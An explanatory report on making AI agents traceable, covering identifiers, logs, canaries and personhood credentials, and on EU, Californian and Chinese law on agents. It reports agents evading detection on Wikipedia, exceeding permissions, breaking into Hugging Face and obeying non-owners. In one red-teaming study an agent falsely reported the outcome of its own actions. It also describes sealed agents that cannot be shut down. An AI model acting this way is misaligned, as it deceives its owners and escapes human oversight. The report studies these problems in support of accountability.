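TomWikiAssist was an easy case because it confessed. HermeneuticMind, the account that editors reported on 19 March, ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections and make it harder to trace. Volunteers still caught it, partly because its writing looked AI-generated, but that sign could disappear as models improve or as operators learn from the cleanup guide. An agent can also edit at a human pace, which makes rules aimed at fast bots less useful.

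Nobody knows how many agents the volunteers have missed, so a list of successful blocks can't show how well the system works. The Zurich experiment is valuable evidence because the researchers knew exactly which accounts were theirs. Many of those accounts apparently wrote to people for months on a forum with active moderators and a clear rule. Wikipedia could run a similar test, with its editors' agreement, by planting a few AI-written drafts where readers won't see them and counting how many the patrollers find.

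In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). It attributed several kinds of unauthorised activity to undisclosed agents that the foundation believed were run by OpenAI, a much larger operator. Almost all of their edits were tests in sandboxes, which are practice areas that general readers don't see. The bot policy allows a few such tests without approval. A few others changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation thought they were probably meant to turn it into a way of fetching data from other sites.

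The agents also made millions of requests for data, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikidata search service in May. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had not verified that its agents were responsible for the outage, according to Mint's *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage*.

The foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate, but it was concerned about the effort needed to work out whose agents they were. A public edit history shows what an account changed, but not which company is behind the account. Many of the data requests also left no edit for a volunteer to notice, so the foundation had to run its own investigation.

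Blocking an account on Wikipedia could not solve this either, because administrators can't make the operator turn off the agent, and the operator may send it back under another name. At a minimum, the foundation demands that AI companies make their agents easy for site owners to identify, so that the owners can decide how the agents may use their services.

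## Proposals to make agents traceable

The Wikimedia Foundation had to investigate for itself whose agents had used its sites, and could name only the company it believed was responsible. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and various co-authors have proposed ways to make agents easier to trace. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) compares identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) describes what an identifier could contain and how a platform could check it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) adds ways to link an agent to a person, withdraw its certificates and undo its actions.

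All three papers describe designs, not working systems, and the ID paper recommends only limited experiments. The designs mostly assume that a company, which Chan and colleagues call the deployer, runs the agent or the model inside it as a service. The deployer is often also the model provider, and the operator is its customer. Because the deployer already handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs, it can label and record the agent's actions.

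### What an identifier contains

In the ID paper, an agent identifier consists of a unique string and a set of attributes. The string refers to one instance, roughly a single running copy of an AI system with its own user and history. Two copies of the same model can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one. A label with only the model's name wouldn't let a platform identify which copy was causing trouble, and anybody could fake it.

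The basic design uses one half of the string for the system and the other for the instance. One copy of an imaginary agent might be "matchmaker3:58201" and the next "matchmaker3:58202". Chan and colleagues suggest attaching three things to the string, or linking to them:

- documentation of the system
- a database of past incidents
- the identifiers of any agents that created this one, or that it created.

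The third item is included because an agent can split a job among helpers. If it starts a hundred helpers and each writes to one person, the links show that all hundred messages belong to one campaign.

"Visibility into AI Agents" lists further attributes, such as the agent's goals, the tools it can use and the people involved in running it. More detail would help an investigator but would also reveal more about the user, so Chan and colleagues would collect more only as the risk rises. "IDs for AI Systems" suggests that including the user's identity may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. It presents identifiers as most worthwhile where agents make financial transactions or contact real people.

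### Who issues it and how a platform checks it

The deployer would issue an identifier whenever a customer starts a new instance and keep the same one if the customer reopens a saved session. Someone must also connect the identifier to a person or company. The infrastructure paper calls this identity binding, which involves confirming who the operator is and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions.

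Chan and colleagues compare an agent's identifier to a licence plate. A witness can report a car without knowing the driver's name, because a registry holds it. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it only under agreed conditions. The link to the operator is only as reliable as the initial identity check. Banks have to check who their customers are, but many online services have only an email address and a pseudonym.

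A platform that receives an agent's identifier has to rule out three kinds of fraud. The first is altering the identifier in transit, which the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic already prevents. The second is inventing an identifier in a deployer's name. To prevent this, the deployer can sign the identifier with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The third is copying a genuine identifier onto a different agent. Preventing this requires binding the identifier to the particular message, much as some technical standards bind a record of origin to an image.

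Even a genuine identifier can lead to wrong information. The ID paper notes that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the documentation it published with the first version. The paper also warns that a fake identifier could get an innocent user accused, so investigators should not rely on an identifier alone.

### Logs and revocation

Deployers and platforms would each keep activity logs, because each sees a different part of what happened. A deployer can record the operator's instructions and the agent's outputs, while a platform can record whom the agent contacted and how those people responded.

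Real-time monitoring doesn't require anyone to store a log. An automatic filter could pause an agent that exceeds a message limit until its user approves more. Such filters work best for clear rules because they must act immediately. Investigating harm that appears weeks later requires a stored record, and deployers may not keep one for long. According to the visibility paper, Google offered some customers a "no-logging" service that kept logs for only 72 hours.

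Revocation can mean several things. A platform can cancel an agent's access, but the agent may then move to another site. A certifier can withdraw a certificate stating, for example, that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions. The deployer can stop the agent altogether. The infrastructure paper does not specify exactly when a certifier should withdraw a certificate, but it notes that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated as the agent continues to run.

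Blocking one identifier achieves little if the operator can start a new session and receive another. If each identifier were linked to its operator and carried the record of that operator's past incidents, a block could also apply to new sessions. Effective revocation therefore requires identity binding, at least against operators determined to return.

### Why the agent should not keep the only record

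*Governing AI Agents* notes that agents can automatically produce detailed records of their own activity, but the experiment in *Agents of Chaos* gives a reason not to depend on those records. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents fail. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with email, a memory, a chat server and broad control over the machine.

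Some agents obeyed people who did not own them. One researcher, Natalie, asked Ash, an agent she did not own, to keep a fictional password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered a "nuclear" alternative, which Natalie approved twice. Ash then reported that it had reset the email account, but it had actually disabled its own email program and lost access to its mail. The researchers also found agents that reported deleting confidential information that was still there.

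An identifier would have led an investigator to Ash's owner, who did not give the order. Ash's own report would not have been a reliable record of what it had done, and the agents could edit their memories and daily logs. An operator can also destroy such files, as MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator did by deleting the agent's machine. The deployer and the platform therefore need copies of these records that neither the agent nor its operator can change or delete.

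The study does not show how often such failures happen, because the researchers were looking for examples. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent's channels. But an agent that writes to strangers will receive replies from them, so its operator can't fully follow that advice.

### One unwanted introduction, from complaint to operator

Suppose a man called Finn runs a matchmaking agent for professionals, and it decides that Ben and Dev should meet. Neither of them asked for this. Two scenarios in the ID paper, one about a malfunctioning agent and the other about scam calls, suggest how a complaint could reach Finn if everyone used the scheme:

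1. Finn opens an account with a deployer, which checks his identity and stores his name. The agent's identifier names the deployer but not Finn.
2. The agent starts a helper to write messages. The deployer gives the helper its own identifier, with a link to the first agent.
3. The helper writes to Dev on a networking site. The site checks the deployer's signature, confirms that the identifier belongs to this message and records both. Dev sees a label telling him that an AI agent wrote it.
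4. Dev reports the message. The site searches its records and finds 300 similar messages from helpers with the same parent. It blocks them all and sends the deployer a report.
5. The deployer follows the link from the helper to the parent and from there to Finn's account. Its log shows that Finn told the agent to "connect people who should know each other" and set no limit on messages. It pauses the agent and asks Finn to explain.
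6. The deployer tells Dev what it found without naming Finn. If Dev wants to sue, he asks a court to order the release of the name.

Without identifiers, the site could still have blocked the accounts it noticed, but it could not easily have connected the helpers to one another or told the deployer which customer to look for. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that in their scam-call scenario, the police might have traced the operator through internet addresses anyway, so identifiers may only save time.

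Step 5 is the weak point because the deployer makes money from Finn, who is its customer, and may ignore a report from Dev, who is not. According to the infrastructure paper, several organisations already collect reports of AI incidents, but nothing commits governments or companies to respond. Tracing an agent identifies an actor to question, but Bovens's definition of accountability also requires a forum that will question that actor.

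Tracing also cannot undo the introduction. The infrastructure paper recommends "rollbacks", which void or reverse an agent's actions, as a bank does with a fraudulent payment. The networking site could delete the helper's message, but Ben and Dev would still know each other if they had already met.

### Tracing an agent that has no identifier

Finn may use a deployer that issues no identifiers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find him without requiring advance registration. The method relies on most capable agents sending what they read to a model provider, which logs it under a customer's account.

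With Dev's permission, the site's abuse team replies to the agent and includes a code it has just invented, such as "RMA-7T4Q19". When the agent processes the reply, the code enters the provider's log. The team then asks providers to search their logs from a narrow period for the code. A match identifies the account, and the provider can warn the customer, stop the agent or preserve evidence for a court.

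Chocron and colleagues call the planted signal a canary. An operator who expects one can filter out strange codes or have another program rewrite every message before the agent reads it. To counter this, the researchers hide the signal in something the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so that the agent can't respond sensibly if the operator removes it. In their tests, the codes were almost perfectly reliable when the operator wasn't hiding, and the subtler signals survived attempts to disguise them.

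Unlike the string that a Wikipedia editor used to try to stop TomWikiAssist, each canary is new and relies only on the provider to cooperate, not on the agent to obey.

The method works only if the agent is still reading, the provider keeps logs, and an authorised body makes the request. It can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on private hardware. Chocron and colleagues concede that investigators can already trace individual agents by combining records from several organisations, but they doubt that anyone can keep doing this by hand as agents multiply. In 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself, but it had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible from the traffic. The connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations converged.

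### Proving that an account is human

A platform could instead ask people to prove that they are people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets people do this without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper on how to design them, describes an issuer, a user who holds the credential, and a service that checks it. The check can use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. One existing system of this general type uses iris scans to show that each applicant is a different person.

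Checking that each account belongs to a different person matters as much as checking that the account holder is human. If r/changemyview had required credentials proving both, the Zurich researchers would have needed dozens of willing people to run dozens of accounts. However, the credentials would not have revealed that an AI wrote the comments, because a person can pass the check and then let an agent use the account.

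| | Agent identifier | Personhood credential | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Which agent acted | That a real person holds the credential | Which customer's agent read a particular message |
| Who can find the operator | The deployer or an intermediary | Nobody, from the credential alone | The model provider |
| Needs registration beforehand | Yes | Yes | No, beyond the provider's ordinary account |
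| Easiest way round it | Run an unlabelled agent | Lend the account to an agent | Run the model privately |

The first two proposals could work together. In the infrastructure paper, identity binding may reveal only that a real person is responsible for an agent. That might reassure Dev when an agent first contacts him. But if he has a serious complaint, a credential designed to conceal its owner won't lead him to Finn, so someone else would still have to keep a record of Finn's name.

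### What agents and platforms do now

Few agents identify themselves in a way that a website can check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Makers of business agents often leave disclosure to the companies that use their products.

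Seven of the 30 agents in the Index had published, stable browser labels and internet addresses, which a site needs to recognise them. Six used labels like Chrome's and addresses like those of ordinary homes. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, using a standard called HTTP Message Signatures. A website can check each signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. As the Index describes it, the signature identifies the product and not the customer using it, so a site with a complaint would still need OpenAI's help to identify the customer.

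Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents, so some agents may disclose more than their makers have written down. Four companies sent substantive comments. The Index also covers finished products, mostly from companies, and a survey of programs that people run for themselves could find less disclosure.

Some companies dispute that an agent acting for a person needs to identify itself to websites. Perplexity, which makes a browser agent called Comet, argues that its assistants work "just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user. It uses this argument to justify ignoring the files in which websites list pages that automated visitors should avoid. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. The comparison is reasonable when an agent reads a page for someone, but much weaker when it writes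 to strangers, because a human assistant normally says whom they work for.

Two technical standards for connecting agents have spread further. Of the 30 agents, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, which links an agent to tools, and six supported a protocol that lets agents talk to one another. These figures don't measure whether a platform can find out who is responsible for an agent. Leon Staufer, the Index's lead author, said there were no established standards for how agents should behave on the web, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

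The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 which, according to *Agents of Chaos*, named identity, authorisation and security as priorities. These priorities don't yet give platforms anything to check. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) called infrastructure for identifying agents increasingly important, but found that methods for detecting and remedying the harm agents do were less mature.

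### Agents that hold their own keys

All these schemes depend on someone being able to stop an agent after tracing it. The owner of an ordinary agent can stop paying for it, and the model provider can close the account. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports interviews with founders, developers and experts involved with agents designed to avoid both controls.

Such an agent holds its own private keys, the secret codes that control its money and accounts. It can keep them in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot inspect or change. It can run on a freely downloadable model instead of a company's service, and some networks pay volunteers to supply the computers. Its payments go through a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together.

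The first well-known example was Truth Terminal, an absurdist chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey launched in 2024. According to Hu and colleagues, it managed its own Twitter account and cryptocurrency wallet and obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. By December 2024, the total market value of such agents had reached $10 billion, though the market was speculative. These agents can issue digital tokens and use them as rewards, so they can attract followers with money as well as posts. Such an agent could therefore change a social network considerably without an owner directing it.

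Hu and colleagues found that the people who build these agents wanted privacy, resistance to censorship, community ownership and less dependence on central authorities. Supporters also hope to avoid human error and corruption. If an agent manages a group's shared fund, for example, its creator can't quietly take the money or favour a friend. Some see such agents as a common resource, because nobody can manipulate them for private gain.

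But the seal also keeps people from correcting the agent's mistakes. Language models can invent facts, misread their goals or be tricked into following an attacker's instructions, and there may be no way to turn off a sealed agent that does so. Hu and colleagues point out that "trustless" technology often only moves trust from an institution to code, hardware or a system of governance.

One proposal is to carefully design the protocols agents use to deal with one another, with "flexible fail-safes" to make the agents worthy of trust. A fail-safe restores some of the power that the founders wanted to remove, so the difficulty is deciding who should hold it. Builders could divide that power, perhaps by requiring several independent people to agree before an agent is paused. They would have to include this before launch, because adding it later might be impossible.

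The sealed hardware can prove which program is running, so an affected person could learn exactly what code had contacted them. However, the proof doesn't identify anyone accountable for that code. The ship-arrest model of Leibo and colleagues is also hard to apply, because a court can't easily seize a wallet if only the agent has the key.

The agent still needs other people's services. Truth Terminal had its own wallet, but it used Twitter, which could have suspended its account. "Visibility into AI Agents" suggests that platforms and tool providers could refuse agents that lack identifiers, and that companies renting out computers could ask about very large deployments. A platform that refused an agent would protect its own users, but the agent could keep running and try another platform.

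### Evasion, anonymity and the power of issuers

Operators can avoid an identifier by running their own agent, choosing a deployer that issues no identifiers, or borrowing someone else's identifier. They can also copy a conversation into a new session by hand, which breaks the link between the two sessions. Honest operators also have a reason to avoid identifiers, since Match bars outside agents from its dating apps and players labelled as AI earned less in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game.

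Chan and colleagues propose making it easier to label an agent than to leave it unlabelled. Platforms could limit how fast unlabelled visitors may act, which would slow down an agent but hardly bother a person. They could also give labelled agents simpler and faster access. A free, automatic service could issue identifiers to people who run their own agents, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites. These measures would probably get careless and well-meaning operators, who cause a good deal of unwanted contact, to label their agents. They would do much less to stop someone who plans to harass people and is willing to work slowly.

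A loss of anonymity is harder to avoid. As agents take over more of a person's affairs, records of their activity reveal more about that person's life. Sites could use a long-lasting identifier to track an agent across the web, as they use cookies to track a browser, and attackers could pick out agents whose owners are valuable targets. Less anonymity can also deter whistleblowers. The visibility paper proposes giving most investigators only totals or records without names, and releasing a name only for a compelling reason, perhaps after an independent person has approved the request.

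That protection depends on who approves requests. Canaries carry the same danger, even though Chocron and colleagues propose that providers authenticate each request, limit the number of requests and keep a record for audit. A government could plant a phrase in a banned article and ask providers whose agents had read it. Providers would need grounds for refusing requests from lawful authorities as well as from unauthorised parties.

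Issuers would also gain power over who may use an agent. Nearly all the agents in the Index ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. If platforms accepted identifiers only from the companies that make these models, three firms could largely decide which agents reached people and how much the agents' users had to reveal. Certifiers can also fail to check what they certify. According to the infrastructure paper, TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and one researcher found certified sites less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

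These dangers are a good argument against requiring an identifier for everything an agent does. A platform could require an identifier from an agent that writes to hundreds of strangers but not from an agent that helps its owner answer messages. It could also accept identifiers from several independent issuers.

### A name without a measure of harm

Dev could report Finn's agent because he received a message with an identifier attached. Carla, the go-between whom the introduction bypasses, received nothing, so the six steps never start for her. If she found out about the agent, she could use the logs to identify Finn and prove that the introduction happened, but not to show what she lost because of it.

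Chan and colleagues deliberately leave such diffuse effects out of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, but *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that some harms become clear only when someone combines many cases over a long period. It suggests keeping some logs well beyond an agent's lifetime and combining records from different agents. Even then, someone has to compare what the agents did with a record of what happened to people's ties, which usually only the platform has.

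Identifiers would help a platform count its agents and would also make that comparison much easier, because the platform could mark which new ties began with an agent's message. It could then look for people who lost contacts or influence after a burst of introductions. Carla would learn about Finn's agent only if the platform looked for people in her position and told them what it found.

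## What the law requires before harm occurs

The identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose are voluntary, but since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required the makers of AI agents to ensure that people know when they are dealing with one. Other rules already in force ban some kinds of manipulation, require large platforms to examine their own recommendation systems, and limit what people may do with each other's data. Most of these duties fall on companies, and someone who runs an agent at home for private reasons has few of them.

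### The duty to disclose an AI

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Article 50(1) requires providers to design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction. A company that supplies only the underlying model does not have this duty.

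The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply these obligations to agents that book tables, negotiate or handle correspondence. Providers often can't predict when an agent will interact with a stranger. When they can't, they must build the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever such contact is reasonably likely. An AI label at the top of an email would be enough, but a line in the terms and conditions, hidden metadata or a vague word such as "assistant" would not.

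Under the guidelines, an agent should also disclose the person it acts for, which would help anyone in Shambaugh's position. But the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50(1) itself mentions only disclosing that the other party is an AI, so a court might not require the agent to name that person. The Commission suggests, as an option, that digital identity wallets could hold verified records of an agent's identity and authority, much like the identifiers that Chan and colleagues describe.

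Several kinds of system fall outside the duty:

- Systems whose artificial nature is obvious. The Commission reads this narrowly, so that an average person must have almost no doubt.
- Recommender systems, because users don't converse with them. LinkedIn's "People You May Know" would not need an AI label under this article.
- AI text that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main party to the conversation.
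- Systems that someone developed and uses solely for scientific research.

The last two matter for anyone who wants to repeat the Zurich experiment on Reddit, where a researcher checked every comment. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell a talking AI from a human, and concludes that the researchers need not disclose the AI. A study like the Zurich one might therefore comply with Article 50 in the EU today while deceiving everyone who took part. Research ethics rules and data protection law would still apply, so the forum's moderators would rely on the same kind of ethics committee that let them down before.

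Article 50 also covers content. Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The voluntary code described in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives companies a recognised way to meet these duties. The code doesn't cover the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI agent.

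A provider that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority, even if the agent never contacted them.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed many obligations for high-risk systems, but not the duty of agents to disclose that they are AI. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, a deadline that has now passed.

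Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that two new bans took effect on the same day. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A general image generator can fall under either ban if it predictably produces such material and its provider lacks adequate safeguards. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that "nudification" apps had made an explicit ban urgent.

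The new bans cover only one way of destroying a person's reputation. They don't cover an agent that falsely accuses Carla of dishonesty, or a fake dating profile that uses her ordinary holiday photos.

### People who run agents for private purposes

Article 2(10) of the AI Act exempts people from the duties of deployers when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Omnibus left this wording in place, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Anyone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally. But according to the European Commission, someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media does not have to label it under the Act.

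The provider still has duties even when the user has none. For example, if a student uses a company's agent to write to strangers, the company must have built the agent to identify itself.

This arrangement works less well for a program like OpenClaw, which people download and connect to a model themselves. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems but not to open-source components that are not AI systems in themselves. OpenClaw's developers could argue that their program is only a component until somebody adds a model.

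The person who adds the model might then be the provider. The Act's definition includes individuals who develop a system and put it into service under their own name, and "putting into service" includes supplying it for one's own use. The private-use exclusion covers only deployers, so it would not exempt this person. This is an interpretation of the definitions, and a court may well reject it for hobbyists, since the Commission's examples of providers who build for their own use are companies and public authorities. If a court rejected it and also accepted the component argument, nobody would have a duty to make such an agent disclose that it is an AI.

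### When influence becomes illegal manipulation

Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
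3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, either to that person or to somebody else.

Because the law covers harm to "somebody else," if an agent in a social network tricks Ana into cutting her tie to Carla, the law can count Carla's loss even though the agent never dealt with Carla.

The threshold for prohibition is high, though. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, in which a system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. An agent that says "Ben works in your field, would you like to meet him?" is persuading. An agent that invents a mutual friend to get a reply is deceptive, but if the only result is a wasted meeting, that is unlikely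 to count as significant harm.

A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness does not qualify, because anyone can be lonely. The Act would therefore prohibit a dating or friendship agent that exploits lonely people only if the agent met the general conditions for manipulation.

The guidelines also state that criminal activity is not purely personal, so a fraudster can't use the private-use exclusion. A private person may be able to use it if their agent's bad behavior involves no crime.

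### Could advice to drop a contact be social scoring?

A company could turn the Yale researchers' disengaged rule into a product that watches how members of a community behave, labels some of them uncooperative and advises the others to cut ties with them. Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

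How that applies to a tie-cutting bot is open to interpretation. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, so it probably would not cover the original Yale bots, which followed a rule written entirely by people. A language model that reads messages and classifies people as uncooperative would meet the definition.

The European Commission interprets the other terms broadly. A label can count as a score. Treatment is unfavourable if a person fares worse than others, even without any particular damage. The score need not be the only cause of that treatment, but it must play a sufficiently important part. The company is not exempt merely because its users make the final decision, although the score does not cause the treatment if a user ignores the advice.

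| Test | Bot that judges only the latest behaviour in one group | Bot that keeps a score from work, hobby and dating sites |
|---|---|---|
| Does it classify people over a period of time? | Probably not | Yes |
| Does the score lead to worse treatment? | Yes, if people follow the advice | Yes, if people follow the advice |
| Is the treatment in an unrelated context? | No | Yes, if behaviour at work costs someone a date |
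| Is the treatment disproportionate? | Possibly, if one lapse costs someone every contact | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Likely result | Lawful | Banned |

The difficult case lies between the two, where a bot keeps a running score but uses it only within one community. Because the bot uses the data in the same context it came from, the result depends on whether the treatment is proportionate to the behaviour. Advising people to avoid someone who has harassed members for months seems justified, but it is much harder to defend advising everyone to drop y9 because he was selfish a few times, with no way for him to show that he has changed. A company could reduce the legal risk by letting records of old behaviour expire and letting people contest their label, which would also make the bot fairer.

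None of this is very certain. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement action when the article was published.

### What large platforms owe

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates the platforms where agents and people meet. All but small platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and must not design their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users. Stricter rules apply to platforms that the Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. LinkedIn, X and Wikipedia are among them. A very large platform must:

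- offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user
- assess and reduce "systemic risks" from its service, such as harm to fundamental rights, elections or people's mental well-being
- pay for an independent audit every year
- give approved researchers access to internal data for studies of systemic risk, and let qualifying researchers use public data.

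The risk assessment must cover recommender systems and automated exploitation of the service by outsiders. A platform could therefore reasonably count the agents on its site and measure whether they are displacing human contact. Separate audits of each operator miss this information.

But the DSA does not expressly require that measurement. Its list of risks does not include lost ties, so a researcher who wanted to study people in Carla's position would have to connect their losses to a listed risk, such as discrimination or harm to well-being. LinkedIn tested different introductions on its members, and the DSA does not require a platform to ask members before running such a test.

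Platforms may also resist giving researchers the data access they have a right to. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

None of these duties applies to somebody who runs an agent from home. Under the DSA that person is a user. The platform can suspend the account under its own terms, but the DSA doesn't give any authority the power to audit the agent or demand its instructions. The AI Act's deployer duties don't apply to the platform either, because a platform that merely hosts other people's AI content is not a deployer. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve AI labels and help people detect AI content.

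### Personal data and the household exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply when an individual processes data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". An agent that searches its owner's address book for someone to invite to dinner would normally fall under this exemption, but the companies that process the data for the agent would not.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that a church volunteer who put information about her colleagues on a public web page was not engaged in a private activity, because an unlimited number of people could see it. In *Ryneš* (2014), it reached the same conclusion about a home security camera that also filmed the street.

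These rulings make the GDPR useful where the AI Act is not. Posting a deepfake on social media can still be personal use under the Commission's guidelines, whereas publishing somebody else's data to the whole internet is not personal use under *Lindqvist*. If an agent published a profile of Carla on an open website, its operator would probably need a legal basis, and Carla could object or demand that the operator delete it. Exceptions for journalism and free expression might complicate a dispute over an article like MJ Rathbun's.

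But Carla needs to know who the operator is before she can demand anything from them. The GDPR also protects only data about her, not her place in the network. If Finn's agent introduces Ben to Dev without processing her name, she has no claim under it.

### California and China

Since July 2019, California's bot disclosure law has prohibited using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law goes further than the AI Act in having no general exemption for private individuals, but it covers a much narrower range of purposes. It does not reach messages like the AI Village's thank-you emails, which sold nothing and sought no votes.

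Since January 2026, a second California law, SB 243, has covered companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also give users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue.

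China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public. It required providers to remind users that they were talking to an AI, prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and intervene when they showed signs of dependence.

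SB 243 and the Chinese draft go beyond disclosure by addressing how a long relationship with an AI affects a person. Both are designed for someone who talks to a chatbot, so they fit poorly when an agent approaches a stranger on its owner's behalf. They also don't cover friends whom the user stops seeing.

### Registration and shutdown

None of these laws requires Finn to register his agent before it starts contacting people. The AI Act has a public database for many high-risk systems, but it doesn't cover ordinary personal agents. The Chinese draft required providers to file their algorithms with the regulator, but that filing registers a service, not each copy of an agent that someone runs.

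Regulators also have no single way to stop every copy. The AI Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system already in use, which is practical if the provider runs the system on its own servers. It would not work for copies of OpenClaw on people's own computers.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The shutdown requirement covered only models and copies under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to a freely downloaded model on a hobbyist's machine. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it has no shutdown requirement.

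### A dating profile nobody asked for

Jack Luo's case would show how these rules work together if he had lived in the EU and his agent had opened the profile in December 2026.

| Rule | Would it apply? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, to whoever counts as the agent's provider. People who chat with the agent must learn that it is an AI |
| AI Act, duties of deployers | No, because Luo was looking for a partner, a personal purpose |
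| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Almost certainly not, unless the agent deceived someone and caused significant harm |
| GDPR | To the dating site, yes. To Luo, probably not while the agent handles only his own details and private chats |
| DSA | To the dating site, with fewer duties if it is small |

These rules would help the people Luo's agent matched with more than they would help Luo. The Commission wants agents to disclose themselves to their owners at key steps, such as when the owner authorises something, but Article 50 does not require an agent to get approval before it opens a profile. Dating sites could require that approval in their terms of service, and they have a practical reason to, since an unauthorised profile wastes other members' time.

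June Chong, the model whose photos appeared under another name, would have stronger rights. The DSA would require the site to provide a way to report illegal content and to decide on her report without undue delay. The GDPR would also allow her to demand that the site erase her photos. She could use either remedy only after discovering the profile.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Most of these rules rely heavily on disclosure, for good reasons. People can decide how far to trust a message only if they know what wrote it. A label is easy to add, and a regulator can check for one without judging whether a friendship or an opinion is good for anyone. A label would also have prevented the Zurich accounts' worst deception, because nobody would mistake an account labelled as AI for a survivor of abuse. The Yale bots still worked after the researchers disclosed that they were bots, so honest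 operators may lose little by labelling theirs.

However, the same result suggests that a label may do little to limit a bot's influence. People may also stop noticing labels when every second message has one, a problem the European Commission calls "banner blindness".

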